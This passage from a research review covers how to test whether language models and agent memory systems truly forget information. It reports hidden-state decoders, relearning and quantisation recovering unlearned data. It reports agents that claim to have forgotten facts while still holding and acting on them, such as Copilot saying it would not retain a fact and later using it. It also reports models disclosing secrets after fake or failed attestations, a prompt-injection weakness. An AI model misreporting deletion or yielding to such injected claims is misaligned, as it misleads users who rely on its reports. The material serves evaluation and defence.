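The individual disclosures are better evidence than the overall success rates. Gupta and colleagues report that 73% to 84% of the attacks on the four models succeeded, against 87.5% on the unprotected model. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the judge was wrong about three. Its errors included counting an invented pair of jobs for an author's parents as a leak and missing the "LGBTQ+" answer.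 Gupta and colleagues also report no success rate for a control model that never saw the information, which would sometimes correctly guess an author's sex or favourite themes.

Singh and colleagues asked models about obscure, hard-to-guess historical facts, such as which mountain exploded in the 1883 Krakatoa eruption. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on 15 rewordings of the question, each asked both alone and after a few unrelated questions and answers. For one model unlearned with RMU, this method raised the share of facts recovered by 43 percentage points over asking each question once.

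### A little more training

A *relearning test* trains the unlearned model briefly and checks whether the lost knowledge returns. If a few steps bring back what originally took a long time to learn, the weights probably still held most of it.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM UNLEARNING EVALUATION WITH TRIAGE*, applied one such test to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Extra training raised accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a variant called Adaptive-RMU. Methods that cut the original accuracy by 55% to 59% left the model guessing among four options, which gives about 25% accuracy, so the original must have been near 58%. RMU had cut it by 48%, or about 28 points, so the extra training restored nearly all of that loss.

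TRIAGE, their evaluation framework, also helps to explain the models that didn't recover. It estimates how sensitive each weight is to a set of texts *C* by averaging the squared gradients:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

It then measures how far these values moved during unlearning, separately for the unwanted topic, neighbouring topics and general text. Three methods barely changed the model, and further training changed its accuracy by about half a point at most. Three others altered its handling of general text so badly that it hardly worked, and further training restored at most 1.2 points. Somebody who looked only at the relearning scores might mistake these broken models for the most thoroughly unlearned ones. The other five methods changed the model without wrecking it, and in each case further training brought back some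 knowledge, between 6 and 30 points.

The further training in a relearning test may teach a model the answers afresh. Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment offers some evidence against this, since the same training taught the three barely changed models almost nothing new. New learning is a greater concern in a test on MUSE reported in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026). Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles and then asked for continuations. The SimNPO model's score rose from 14 to 79, well above the 56 of the model that had never unlearned anything, so some of the rise must have been new learning. Giving the same 75 steps to a control model that had never seen the articles would show how much.

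### Reading the hidden states

The last step of a language model turns a hidden state into a score for every possible next word, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If there are only two possible words, scores of 3 and 1 give the first word a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 8 and 6.

Reisizadeh and colleagues use this to prove that a model can hide information completely. Suppose a fact shifts the hidden state along a direction that raises or lowers all the scores together. The model's words then reveal nothing about the fact, but anyone who can read the hidden state can recover it. In general, if a shift of one unit changes the scores by at most ε, apart from the part common to all words, they show that

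$$I(\text{fact};\,\text{next word}) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that the next word gives about the fact, and μ is how far, on average, each version of the fact shifts the hidden state. Unlearning can make ε tiny by adjusting only the last step. The information in the hidden state doesn't depend on ε at all.

To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers trained a new last step, or *decoder*, for each layer of a model. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested them on the other 20%. One MUSE question was what year a celebrity's stag party took place. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Decoders applied to a layer near the end of the same models all gave the correct answer, 2005.

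On WMDP, RMU did better than NPO and SimNPO on the multiple-choice test. Its developers had also checked its hidden states with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to pick the right multiple-choice answer, and had found little. But a decoder that could write free text got considerably more hazardous content out of RMU's hidden states than out of those of the other two methods. A method can pass a multiple-choice probe just by disturbing the ranking of a few options.

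These figures also lack a control. A decoder trained on 80% of the questions may learn which kinds of answer are common, so it might do fairly well even on a model that never saw the material. The test requires access to the model's internals, so the seller could run it only with the buyer's help.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model against such decoders while it unlearned. After the 75 steps of further training, this model scored 27 on continuing the news articles, compared with 42 for NPO. On questions about the articles' contents, which didn't require exact wording, it scored 45, compared with 50 for NPO, so its advantage was much smaller.

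### Fewer bits

Companies often store each weight in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. This is called *quantisation*, and it can undo unlearning by accident. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, give the usual formula, which rounds a weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

Four bits can represent 16 values, so if a model's weights lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the step between evenly spaced values is 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so the original and unlearned models have the same weight in their four-bit versions. If a weight starts exactly on one of the 16 values, rounding returns it there after any change of less than half a step. For weights scattered evenly between the values, rounding erases a change of a fifth of a step about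 80% of the time. With eight bits, the step over roughly the same range is 0.00625, and 0.32 and 0.34 become 0.319 and 0.338, so the change survives.

Unlearning methods tend to make small changes because large ones damage the rest of the model, which leaves them exposed to this effect. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured it on MUSE for several methods, including one of their own called MASC. The table gives their scores for continuing the forgotten text word for word:

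| Model | Books, before rounding | Books, 4 bits | News, before rounding | News, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.0 | 57.3 | 46.4 |
| Retrained without the text | 14.5 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.0 | 49.2 | 6.3 | 39.4 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |

SimNPO's jump from 0 to 71 after rounding is the clearest evidence so far that a model can pass a test with the information still in its weights. Rounding involves no training, so it can't have taught the model the books, and the retrained control shows that 71 is far more than guesswork would achieve. Rounding recovered nothing for RMU, the method that did very badly under relearning.

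### Methods that held up better

Singh and colleagues think the weakness lies in the methods available so far. Their own, JensUn, trains a model to reply "No idea" to the unwanted questions and to answer the others as before. It measures the distance between the model's current probabilities *P* and the desired ones *Q* by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

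Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more usual measure. JensUn changes the model more gradually at the start. If the model initially gives the first word of "No idea" a probability of 0.001, the gradient on the model's scores has a size of about 2 with the usual measure and about 0.007 with JensUn. JensUn can therefore train the model for longer without ruining it.

On the historical facts, JensUn brought accuracy under the strict 15-wording test down from 76% to zero, and the quality of the model's other answers hardly suffered. Singh and colleagues then tried to bring the facts back with further training:

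| Unlearning method | Facts recovered before further training | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term, 400 steps | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

In a harder test, they trained the unlearned model on the forgotten facts for two of the five historical topics, then asked it about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. At the original model's rate of 76%, it would have answered about 46. Rounding the weights to eight or four bits didn't recover any of the forgotten facts either.

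Nine answers is still meaningful, given how hard these facts are to guess, but it differs greatly from the results for the older methods. Little of what RMU removed came back here, although Ataee and Triantafillou restored almost everything it had removed from a different model. How much returns evidently depends on the model, the facts and the extra training.

MASC instead lowers the score of each original word only until the model's most likely alternatives can compete with it, and stops once they can do so at enough positions in the text. This gives a provable limit on verbatim copying. If the original word has a probability of at most 0.5 at 18 of 20 positions, the model reproduces the whole passage at most 0.5¹⁸ of the time, or about four times in a million. The limit doesn't cover paraphrases. After the weights were rounded to four bits, MASC kept its result on the Harry Potter books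 but did worse on the news articles, where the model's score on questions about their contents also rose from 19 to 29.

Even those higher scores are below the control's, which isn't entirely good news, because a model that has never read a book will still share some words with it when continuing a passage, as the control's 14.5 shows. MASC's 0.9 suggests that the model is avoiding the text, like a buyer's agent that avoids every bid near $41,000. On MUSE's membership inference scale, the control scored 8 on the books, the original model −57 and MASC −49, so by this measure the unlearned model still looked much more like one that had read them.

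Singh and colleagues tested their own method, JensUn, and Di Gennaro and colleagues tested theirs, MASC. In the studies discussed here, no independent group has confirmed either method. The broader comparisons by Ataee and Triantafillou, Gupta and colleagues, and Reisizadeh and colleagues included neither. Trying a decoder on JensUn would be particularly useful, because a method that teaches a model to say "No idea" may well hide facts instead of removing them. Ranjan and colleagues likewise report that their own method, which concentrates the changes in a few layers, resists rounding, but they claim no formal guarantee of erasure. The relearning, decoder and rounding experiments used models with only 1 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

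### What a pass is worth

A test that recovers a forgotten fact can settle the matter, if the fact is hard to guess and the test didn't teach it. A test that recovers nothing leaves open whether a better one would have succeeded. Let *s* be the probability that a test finds something in a model that still holds the information, and *f* the probability that it seems to find something in a never-exposed control. The result changes the odds that the information remains by a factor of

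$$\frac{s}{f}\ \text{after a recovery,}\qquad \frac{1-s}{1-f}\ \text{after a pass}$$

With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, a recovery makes the odds that the model still holds the information 16 times higher, and a pass makes them about five times lower. But if *s* is really 0.2, a pass lowers the odds by only 16%, while a recovery still makes them four times higher. Researchers can measure *f* by running the test on controls, but they can't measure *s* for a new unlearning method because they don't know in advance where it might leave the information. Linear probes seemed a reasonable check on RMU until somebody trained a decoder that recovered what the probes had missed. A checker who retrained the 200-step version of JensUn only on unrelated facts would have thought it safe, but training on data closer to the topic brought back 23% of the forgotten facts.

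Researchers could remove much of the doubt about the existing results by also running every test on a control model that never saw the material to be forgotten. Training this control takes little compute for TOFU and a manageable amount for MUSE. It's much harder for WMDP, because models pick up hazardous knowledge during their main training, so a control would need a second main training run on filtered data.

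The measures themselves need testing too. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on models that handle both images and text. It checked how well each measure distinguished models known to have seen certain material from models known not to have, and whether the measure remained reliable after rounding and relearning. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on which TOFU's forget quality relies, was the best at detecting exposure but did less well after rounding and relearning. BLEU, a simple count of shared phrases, was the best overall.

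For a single secret, the seller may not need a second model. If its messages contained a random reference number, as Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend, the checker can round the unlearned model's weights, or train the model briefly on unrelated text, and then compare its loss on that number with its loss on unused numbers, which serve as the control.

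## Whether agents' memory systems delete what they are told to

An agent that works for weeks has to keep notes on its conversations, even if the company running it never trains a model on them. Deleting a note is much simpler than changing a model's weights. But in experiments published in 2026, memory systems kept most of what users had told them to forget, even though no one was trying to hide anything.

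### How agents write and delete memories

When new messages arrive, Mem0, the open-source system that Ameur and colleagues connected to Linera, compares embeddings to find related memories in its store. It gives a language model those memories, the new messages and the last few earlier messages, and the model writes new facts or updates existing ones. Mem0 indexes the results, and later searches bring them back into the model's prompt, so the model uses earlier memories to write new ones. In one experiment, Ameur and colleagues counted 967 derived memories from 2,795 messages.

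MemGPT's design is based on operating systems. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes it as having a main context, which the model reads directly, and an external store, from which the model fetches old messages. The model also keeps a running summary of earlier conversations, and each new version builds on the last. A-MEM keeps linked notes and can rewrite related notes when a new message arrives.

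Agents' memory systems offer few ways to delete anything. According to Ohrimenko, the designers of MemGPT and similar systems did not consider deletion at a user's request. A-MEM has no delete operation that a request could trigger. Mem0 has one, but when Ameur and colleagues read the code of version 2.2.1, they found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a separate history table. If the buyer's company deleted the line "won't go under 41k" from its supplier profile, the deletion could create a new copy of the line in a second database.

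Some systems that advertise forgetting only make memories less detailed or harder to find, which *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes from deletion. One system it describes gradually lowers the resolution of old pages in a scrapbook. Another keeps every earlier version of a memory and hides the outdated ones from ordinary searches, which helps auditors but not the seller. In a survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found that researchers had paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve information than to how they discard it.

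### 135 requests to forget

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* introduced a benchmark called BEMULA in October 2026. The benchmark contains 50 synthetic conversations, the longest with about 3,500 turns, in which users make 135 requests to forget. Some requests cover a single fact, while others cover all medical information or everything from a certain period. A few cover something the user never said but that follows from what they did say.

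Each conversation has a second version in which small talk of similar length replaces the requests to forget. The experimenters gave both versions to each memory system and then asked questions in a new session, so the answers had to come from memory. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it could state that fact after the version without the request.

The control conversations mattered most for a system called LangMem, which remembered only 22% of the facts in them when it ran on a small open model. Anyone who looked only at the conversations with deletion requests could have mistaken this poor memory for successful deletion.

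To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact, resist five kinds of trick question about it, keep three unrelated facts and, in most cases, still be able to learn a new fact of the same type. This standard is strict, because a system that answered each of the roughly 15 questions per request correctly 90% of the time, independently, would fail about four requests in five. Six memory systems, tested with up to three language models each, did far worse. The highest pass rate was 1.5% (two of 135 requests), and most were zero.

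The scores for single questions show where they went wrong. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| System | What it does with a request to forget | Requested facts forgotten | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search over messages | Stores the request as one more message | 15% | 67% |
| Mem0 | Could update its memories, but rarely does | 9% | 80% |
| LightMem | Nothing during the conversation, since it updates its memories offline | 18% | 88% |
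| SimpleMem | Never edits a note once it has written it | 16% | 83% |
| A-MEM | Sometimes rewrites a related note | 33% | 59% |
| LangMem | Deletes, but too much | 38% | 20% |

In most of these systems, the request to forget never changed the memory store. LangMem did delete facts, including a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. It did better with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, forgetting 41% of the facts it was told to forget and keeping 74% of the others.

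Requests to replace an old value with a new one seemed to work, since every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time with the two stronger models. But the old value was usually still in memory, and no system resisted more than about 30% of the trick questions about it.

The conversations are synthetic, and a language model graded the answers, though it agreed with human graders on 98 of 100 sampled items. An agreement from the buyer's agent to forget the price gives the seller almost no evidence that the price is gone from the agent's memory store, because somebody still has to run a delete operation on the right entries.

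### Deleting the record but not the summary

Running that operation isn't always enough either. In AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues gave an agent a made-up secret, let the memory software write a summary that included it, and then deleted the original record. A control agent that never saw the secret went through the same steps with a neutral message instead. Both agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

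When asked one direct question, 68% of 200 agents produced the secret, as did 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secrets and wording. None of the 400 controls did. When the software kept only the original records and no summaries, deletion worked and the question recovered nothing.

In this experiment, the summary was a word-for-word copy of the records, and Saleh and colleagues deliberately left it in place. The figure of about two thirds therefore measures how readily a model repeats a secret it can still read, not how often real products leave such a copy behind. The figure also averages two very different cases. In 50 of the first 200 agents, the secret was spread over several records, and the question recovered none of those secrets. It recovered 136 of the other 150, or 91%.

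A further experiment showed that splitting up a secret does not protect it if the agent can put it back together. Each secret was a code made of a region, a word and a number. The memory held the three labelled parts separately, along with the rule for joining them, but not the complete code. Three models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes. When the experimenters left out the number, no model gave a complete code, but one still disclosed the region and the word in nearly every case. The buyer's agent could similarly work out the seller's lowest price from two notes, one giving the asking price as $50,000 and one saying that the seller can come down by $9,000.

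Saleh and colleagues also compared ways of questioning the agent, allowing up to ten questions chosen from seven templates. A fixed script written by experts recovered about 74% of the secrets, and two questioners trained by reinforcement learning did exactly as well. A language model that chose its own questions recovered 55% in the first group, fewer than the single direct question did. Of 3,088 recoveries across all these tests, 3,081 came on the first question, so asking again adds little when a secret is in a summary in plain words.

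Two of the models received an official score of zero because the requested answer format did not match the scoring program, although their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. After Saleh and colleagues corrected the format, the official scores rose to 72% and 75%.

Testing whether an agent has forgotten a secret can put the secret back in its memory, if the agent states it in reply to a test question and then saves the reply. Of the 76 Qwen agents that had disclosed the secret, 64 repeated it in a new session when they were not allowed to save it, and all 76 did when they were. The other two models showed no consistent effect. A filter that blocked agents from saving the secret kept it from returning to memory this way, but left the copy in the summary. The seller's agent should therefore ask the buyer to switch off saving before the test begins.

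### How one message taints the next

Ohrimenko tried commercial chatbots in August 2026. ChatGPT mentioned a fact in the exchange right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and told the user it would not retain it, but later referred to it because the fact was still in the chat history. These are single examples, but in a larger test with 100 invented people, two small OpenAI models with ordinary conversation memory still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about facts the user had asked them to remove. On another set of facts, one model's accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the removal requests, possibly because each request repeated the fact.

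Google's Gemini lets users delete individual messages, which seems more precise. In Ohrimenko's example, the user told Gemini that they lived in Paris, then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim there and which museums to visit. The user then deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but Gemini's replies about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre remained. When the user asked for help with a job application question about their preferred city, Gemini answered Paris.

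Ohrimenko's remedy, like Linera's, is to record everything the model read before it wrote something. A message *taints* every reply that the model wrote after reading it, and every reply written after reading one of those. The set of messages to delete along with message *m* is

$$\text{Dep}(m)=\{m\}\;\cup\bigcup_{m'\,:\,m\,\in\,\text{context}(m')}\text{Dep}(m')$$

where context(*m*′) is everything the model read before writing *m*′. Suppose a conversation has eight messages, and message 1 is "I live in Paris". The user wrote the odd-numbered messages and the model wrote the even-numbered ones. The model read message 1 before writing messages 2, 4 and 8, but not before writing message 6. Deleting message 1 then means deleting 1, 2, 4 and 8. A search for the word "Paris" would find only messages 1 and 2.

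Showing the model only recent messages doesn't stop information in older ones from reaching it. If the model reads only the last five messages, it doesn't see the user's location in message 1 when it writes message 8. But it does see message 4, which it wrote after reading message 1 and which may repeat the location.

As with Linera, a deletion destroys less if the model reads less before it writes. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore shows the model only the five past messages most similar to the new one. This lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations, but improved it on a set with longer messages.

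In the test with 100 invented people, DeLLM answered 2.5% of questions about deleted facts, compared with 1% to 1.7% for a model with no memory. DeLLM still answered questions about the other facts. Deleting messages by similarity alone matched DeLLM's deletion rate only by removing so many that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%.

Other experiments support deletion by lineage where the records are complete. When Saleh and colleagues deleted every summary that drew on the secret and rebuilt the summaries from the remaining records, their questions recovered nothing. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original record left as much in the summaries as doing nothing. Deleting the summary, replacing it with a redaction marker, and rewriting it without the record each reduced recovery to zero, so any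 of these methods worked as long as it reached every derived copy.

DeLLM's definition of deletion, however, is weaker than Garg and colleagues' standard. DeLLM requires only that the model can no longer read the messages, so a company may mark them as unavailable and keep them on disk.

### Forgetting in the middle of a job

An agent that is still working holds information in more places than its message store. Yao and colleagues tested this on 280 episodes in which an agent received a piece of information and used it in answers, summaries or plans before someone asked for it to be removed. After the stored memory record was deleted, the agent still disclosed the information in 86% to 100% of episodes, exactly as often as when nobody had asked it to forget.

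Telling the agent to forget seemed to work better. In one set of episodes, an agent with that instruction never leaked the information while doing its task. Yao and colleagues then tested the same agent in six ways. They gave it a task that called for the information, asked for it directly, told it to think aloud, asked what it had been told to forget, asked it to list what it knew, and gave it the start of a sentence to complete. In every episode, at least one of the six got the information out. The original task had never called for the information, so the lack of leaks during that task showed very little about whether the agent had forgotten it.

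Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough on its own in 87% to 100% of cases. In AfterDeleteBench, by contrast, further questions hardly helped, but there nobody had told the model to withhold information. An instruction to forget leaves the information in place and suppresses the obvious answers, so the checker needs to ask less obvious questions.

An agent can also use information without stating it. In another test, a user told the agent to avoid one of two very similar suppliers and later withdrew the preference. An agent that had never heard of the preference avoided that supplier 32% of the time, while an agent told to forget it avoided the supplier every time. When the experimenters removed the original statement from an agent's session but left the notes based on it, the agent avoided the supplier 80% of the time. None of the agents mentioned the reason, so a checker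 who searched their replies for it would have passed them all. The same check would pass a buyer's agent that opens at $40,000 because of a price it no longer mentions.

The key-value cache causes a similar problem. Yao and colleagues deleted only the part of the cache that corresponded to the secret. The agent still leaked the secret in up to 93% of episodes, because the model had computed the rest of the cache with the secret in its context.

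The paper's own method restarts the agent from just before the secret arrived and replays everything else. This brought every measure down to the level of the control that was never exposed to the secret. The method recomputed an average of 133 word fragments, compared with 1,235 for starting over, but part of this reduction depended on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the secret.

Replay also leaves later messages from people unchanged. If the buyer's manager read the agent's report and replied "try 41 first", the agent would read that reply again during the replay.

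### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

Even when the software finds the right entry, the delete command may only hide it. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examines the databases in which many agents keep their embeddings. These databases link each vector to its nearest neighbours and search by moving from one to the next. Removing a vector would break some of these links, so the software usually marks it as deleted and skips it in the results.

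The experimenters put 5,000 embeddings into ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500 of them. The database no longer returned them, but all 500 were still in its index file, practically unchanged. A widely used index in the FAISS library has no delete function. Another database, Weaviate, took up more disk space after the deletions than before, which suggests that it also keeps deleted embeddings, though the experimenters could not extract them.

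The experimenters then used a program that turns embeddings back into text. It recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from the deleted entries about real people, and 49.9% of surnames from synthetic patient records. It did badly on real intensive-care notes until they trained it on similar text.

The program recovered no dates of birth or medical record numbers, so it might well fail to recover $41,000 from a vector. But someone who already suspects what the note says could embed the same sentence with a range of prices and look for the closest match to that vector, much as Ameur and colleagues' attacker picked the true sentence from decoys.

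These attacks require access to the raw files. The buyer's own company has that access, and a thief or an insider might, but the seller does not. A seller that queries the database and gets no result learns only that the entry no longer appears in searches. Rebuilding the index removes the vector from the live file but not from older backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues therefore recommend cryptographic erasure, with a separate key for each user.

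### What lineage records miss

With DeLLM, as with Linera, deleting a message doesn't remove a fact that the user also revealed in another message. Ohrimenko points out that the other message may only hint at the fact. For example, someone who has written "I live in Paris" may also mention running next to the Seine.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, measured how much this matters by designing 456 secrets and hiding them in long conversations. In one, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company has hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's own finance chief. Other messages in the conversation reveal the secret when combined, though none does alone: a contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, a note about a dinner names her husband, and a staff list gives his job.

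Let *D* be the messages that state the secret outright, and let each *S* be a smallest group of other messages from which someone could work it out. A deletion *X* succeeds if

$$D\subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X\cap S\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every } S$$

To forget a fact, an agent has to delete every message that states it and at least one message from each group that together reveals it. Suppose a buyer's agent has to forget the seller's lowest price, $41,000. Besides the original disclosure, it has the seller's advertisement at $50,000, a dealer's remark that this seller never gives more than 18% off, and an old email mentioning a $9,000 limit on discounts. The advertisement reveals the lowest price when combined with either of the other two, so the agent has to delete the original disclosure and either the advertisement or both of the other messages.

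Each secret in Zhang and colleagues' tests had about 16 such groups, but three well-chosen deletions were enough on average to break them all. They tested five memory designs with four language models. After the software had deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it, a model shown the surviving evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. They then let a language model choose ten more messages to delete out of 20 candidates. After that, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, mainly because the search that found the candidates relied on similar wording and missed about half of the evidence.

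The assistants appeared to have forgotten much more. In one configuration, the assistant used its own search and found the right answer for only 10% of the secrets after this clean-up, although 44% could still be recovered from its store. A checker who only questioned the assistant would have missed about three quarters of the recoverable secrets.

These results may not carry over to real conversations, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the trails of evidence themselves and nobody knows how common such trails are in practice. Zhang and colleagues also require more than the never-exposed standard does. An agent that received every message except the disclosure could work out the secret just as well, so deleting the disclosure and its descendants is enough to meet that standard. The seller might not be satisfied, but it would then have to ask the buyer to delete the advertisement and the dealer's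 remark too, and the buyer may have every right to keep them.

The same distinction matters when an agent looks up what its model has unlearned. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, used negative preference optimisation to remove material about books and about public figures from small open models, then gave the models tools such as web search. A higher score means that the model revealed more of the forgotten material:

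| | Books | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| After unlearning, no tools | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| After unlearning, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |

With tools, the model that had unlearned the public figures revealed more about them than the original model had from memory. But a model never exposed to those facts could also look them up on the web, so these scores don't show that unlearning failed. To lower the scores, Chen and colleagues trained the model further, penalising it for searching for the forgotten material. The score for public figures fell from 68.6 to 47.5, but this reflects suppressed behaviour rather than forgetting. The seller's minimum price isn't on the web, so the relevant tools in that case are those that search the buyer's own email and files.

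Lineage records also cover only the parts of a system where the software keeps them. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) notes that Saleh and colleagues' clean result applies to a memory store with complete records and a model whose weights never change. It doesn't extend to an agent that also rewrites its own instructions, saves procedures as reusable skills, or trains small add-ons to its model. Mem0's history table is another gap, because the records don't cover it.

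| Where the price may survive | Whether lineage records help |
|---|---|
| Summaries, extracted facts and later replies | Yes, if the software recorded everything the model read |
| Plans and cache of a running agent | Yes, but the agent has to replay its work |
| Vectors marked as deleted | They identify the entry but don't erase it from the file |
| History tables, skills and trained add-ons | Only if the records cover them |
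| Other messages that imply the price | No |
| Outside sources that the agent can search | No |

### Deletion receipts

Some systems issue a receipt when they delete something. Ameur and colleagues mention one called ForgetAgent, which deletes across several layers of memory. Chakraborttii and colleagues' system issues a more formal receipt. When a user asks for deletion, it encrypts the vectors, discards the key and starts a new one. It then hashes the user's identifier, the numbers of the old and new keys and the time, and signs the hash with the company's private key.

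Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the company declared a change of keys at a certain time, and the company can't later deny it, which could help the seller in court. But the calculation doesn't depend on what happened to the old key, so a company that kept it would produce the same receipt.

An honest company could also issue a receipt for an incomplete deletion. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that if the software stores its keys in an ordinary SQLite database, keys removed with the standard delete command can still be recovered from unused parts of the file. They recommend keeping the keys in separate, isolated hardware. The receipt also does not list the memories the agent derived from the price. A signed list of those memories, backed by lineage records, would give an auditor specific items to look for on the buyer's disks.

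## Whether an AI agent can judge the evidence

A signed list of deleted memories, or a valid attestation from a chip, helps the seller only if the seller's agent responds to it correctly. Like any other checker, the agent can reveal the price in response to worthless evidence, or withhold it despite good evidence and lose a sale that both sides wanted.

### Claims and proofs both arrive as text

A language model computes its next word the same way inside a TEE as on an ordinary server, so it can't determine from the computation where it is running. Its only information about its surroundings comes from its context window, where the sentence "you are running inside a TEE" and the result of a genuine cryptographic check both appear as text. The model could call a program to check the signature, but the program's answer would also be text.

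Suppose a dishonest buyer builds a fake TEE that puts exactly the same text *x* in front of the model as a real one would. The model then has to treat the two alike:

$$P(\text{disclose}\mid x,\ \text{real TEE}) = P(\text{disclose}\mid x,\ \text{fake TEE})$$

A model that reveals its secret in 80% of real TEEs also reveals it in 80% of these fakes. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a similar informal argument about agents in general. In one example, someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that can't look up the approval will either pay some cheats or refuse some honest claimants.

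The problem is worst for an agent that negotiates inside the TEE. If the TEE is fake, the buyer controls everything the agent reads, including the result of any check the agent runs. Somebody outside therefore has to verify that the TEE is real before the secret goes in.

### Ten models and an invented attestation

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how models respond to such text. Each model played an inventor's agent, and its instructions explained Stephenson and colleagues' scheme for selling ideas inside a TEE. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details of the invention. There were four conditions:

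1. The instructions said that the model was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak.
2. The instructions said that it was in a TEE, which would erase the talks if they failed.
3. The model got the same assurance and had to call a tool that checked the attestation. The tool reported success.
4. The set-up was the same, but the tool reported failure.

With ten models, ten inventions and five attempts at each combination, this made 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the secret detail it revealed.

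The bare assurance raised average disclosure from 0.303 to 0.445. A passing attestation raised it only slightly more, to 0.468, while a failing one cut it to 0.091. This was lower than when the instructions stated that there was no protection, which makes sense because a failed check suggests that someone is lying.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | No TEE | Claimed TEE | Attestation passes | Attestation fails | Reliance index |
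|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 | 0.09 |
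| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 | −0.81 |

The last column shows how far a model relied on the passing attestation rather than on the bare claim. If *c* is the change in disclosure when the instructions claim a TEE, and *a* is the further change when the attestation passes, the index is

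$$\frac{a}{|c|+|a|}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *c* is 0.053 and *a* is 0.403, so its index is 0.403/0.456, or 0.88. For GPT-4o, *a* is −0.531, so its index is negative. Grok 3 has the highest score although the attestation raised its disclosure by only 0.105, because the index measures proportions rather than amounts.

Three models disclosed less after a passing attestation than after the bare claim. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed nothing in at least half of the runs with a pass. The attestation may not be the only cause, because the model was also told to call the tool and take account of the result, which could itself have reduced disclosure. The passing and failing conditions differ only in the tool's result, and all ten models correctly disclosed more when the check passed than when it failed, although the effect of a pass on disclosure varied greatly between models.

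For a seller, GPT-5.2 is the most worrying case. It revealed 44% of the secret detail after a failed check, and revealing even part of a minimum price would harm the seller. The seven models that disclosed more after a passing check are also a concern, because the experimenters had made up the attestation and none of the runs used a TEE.

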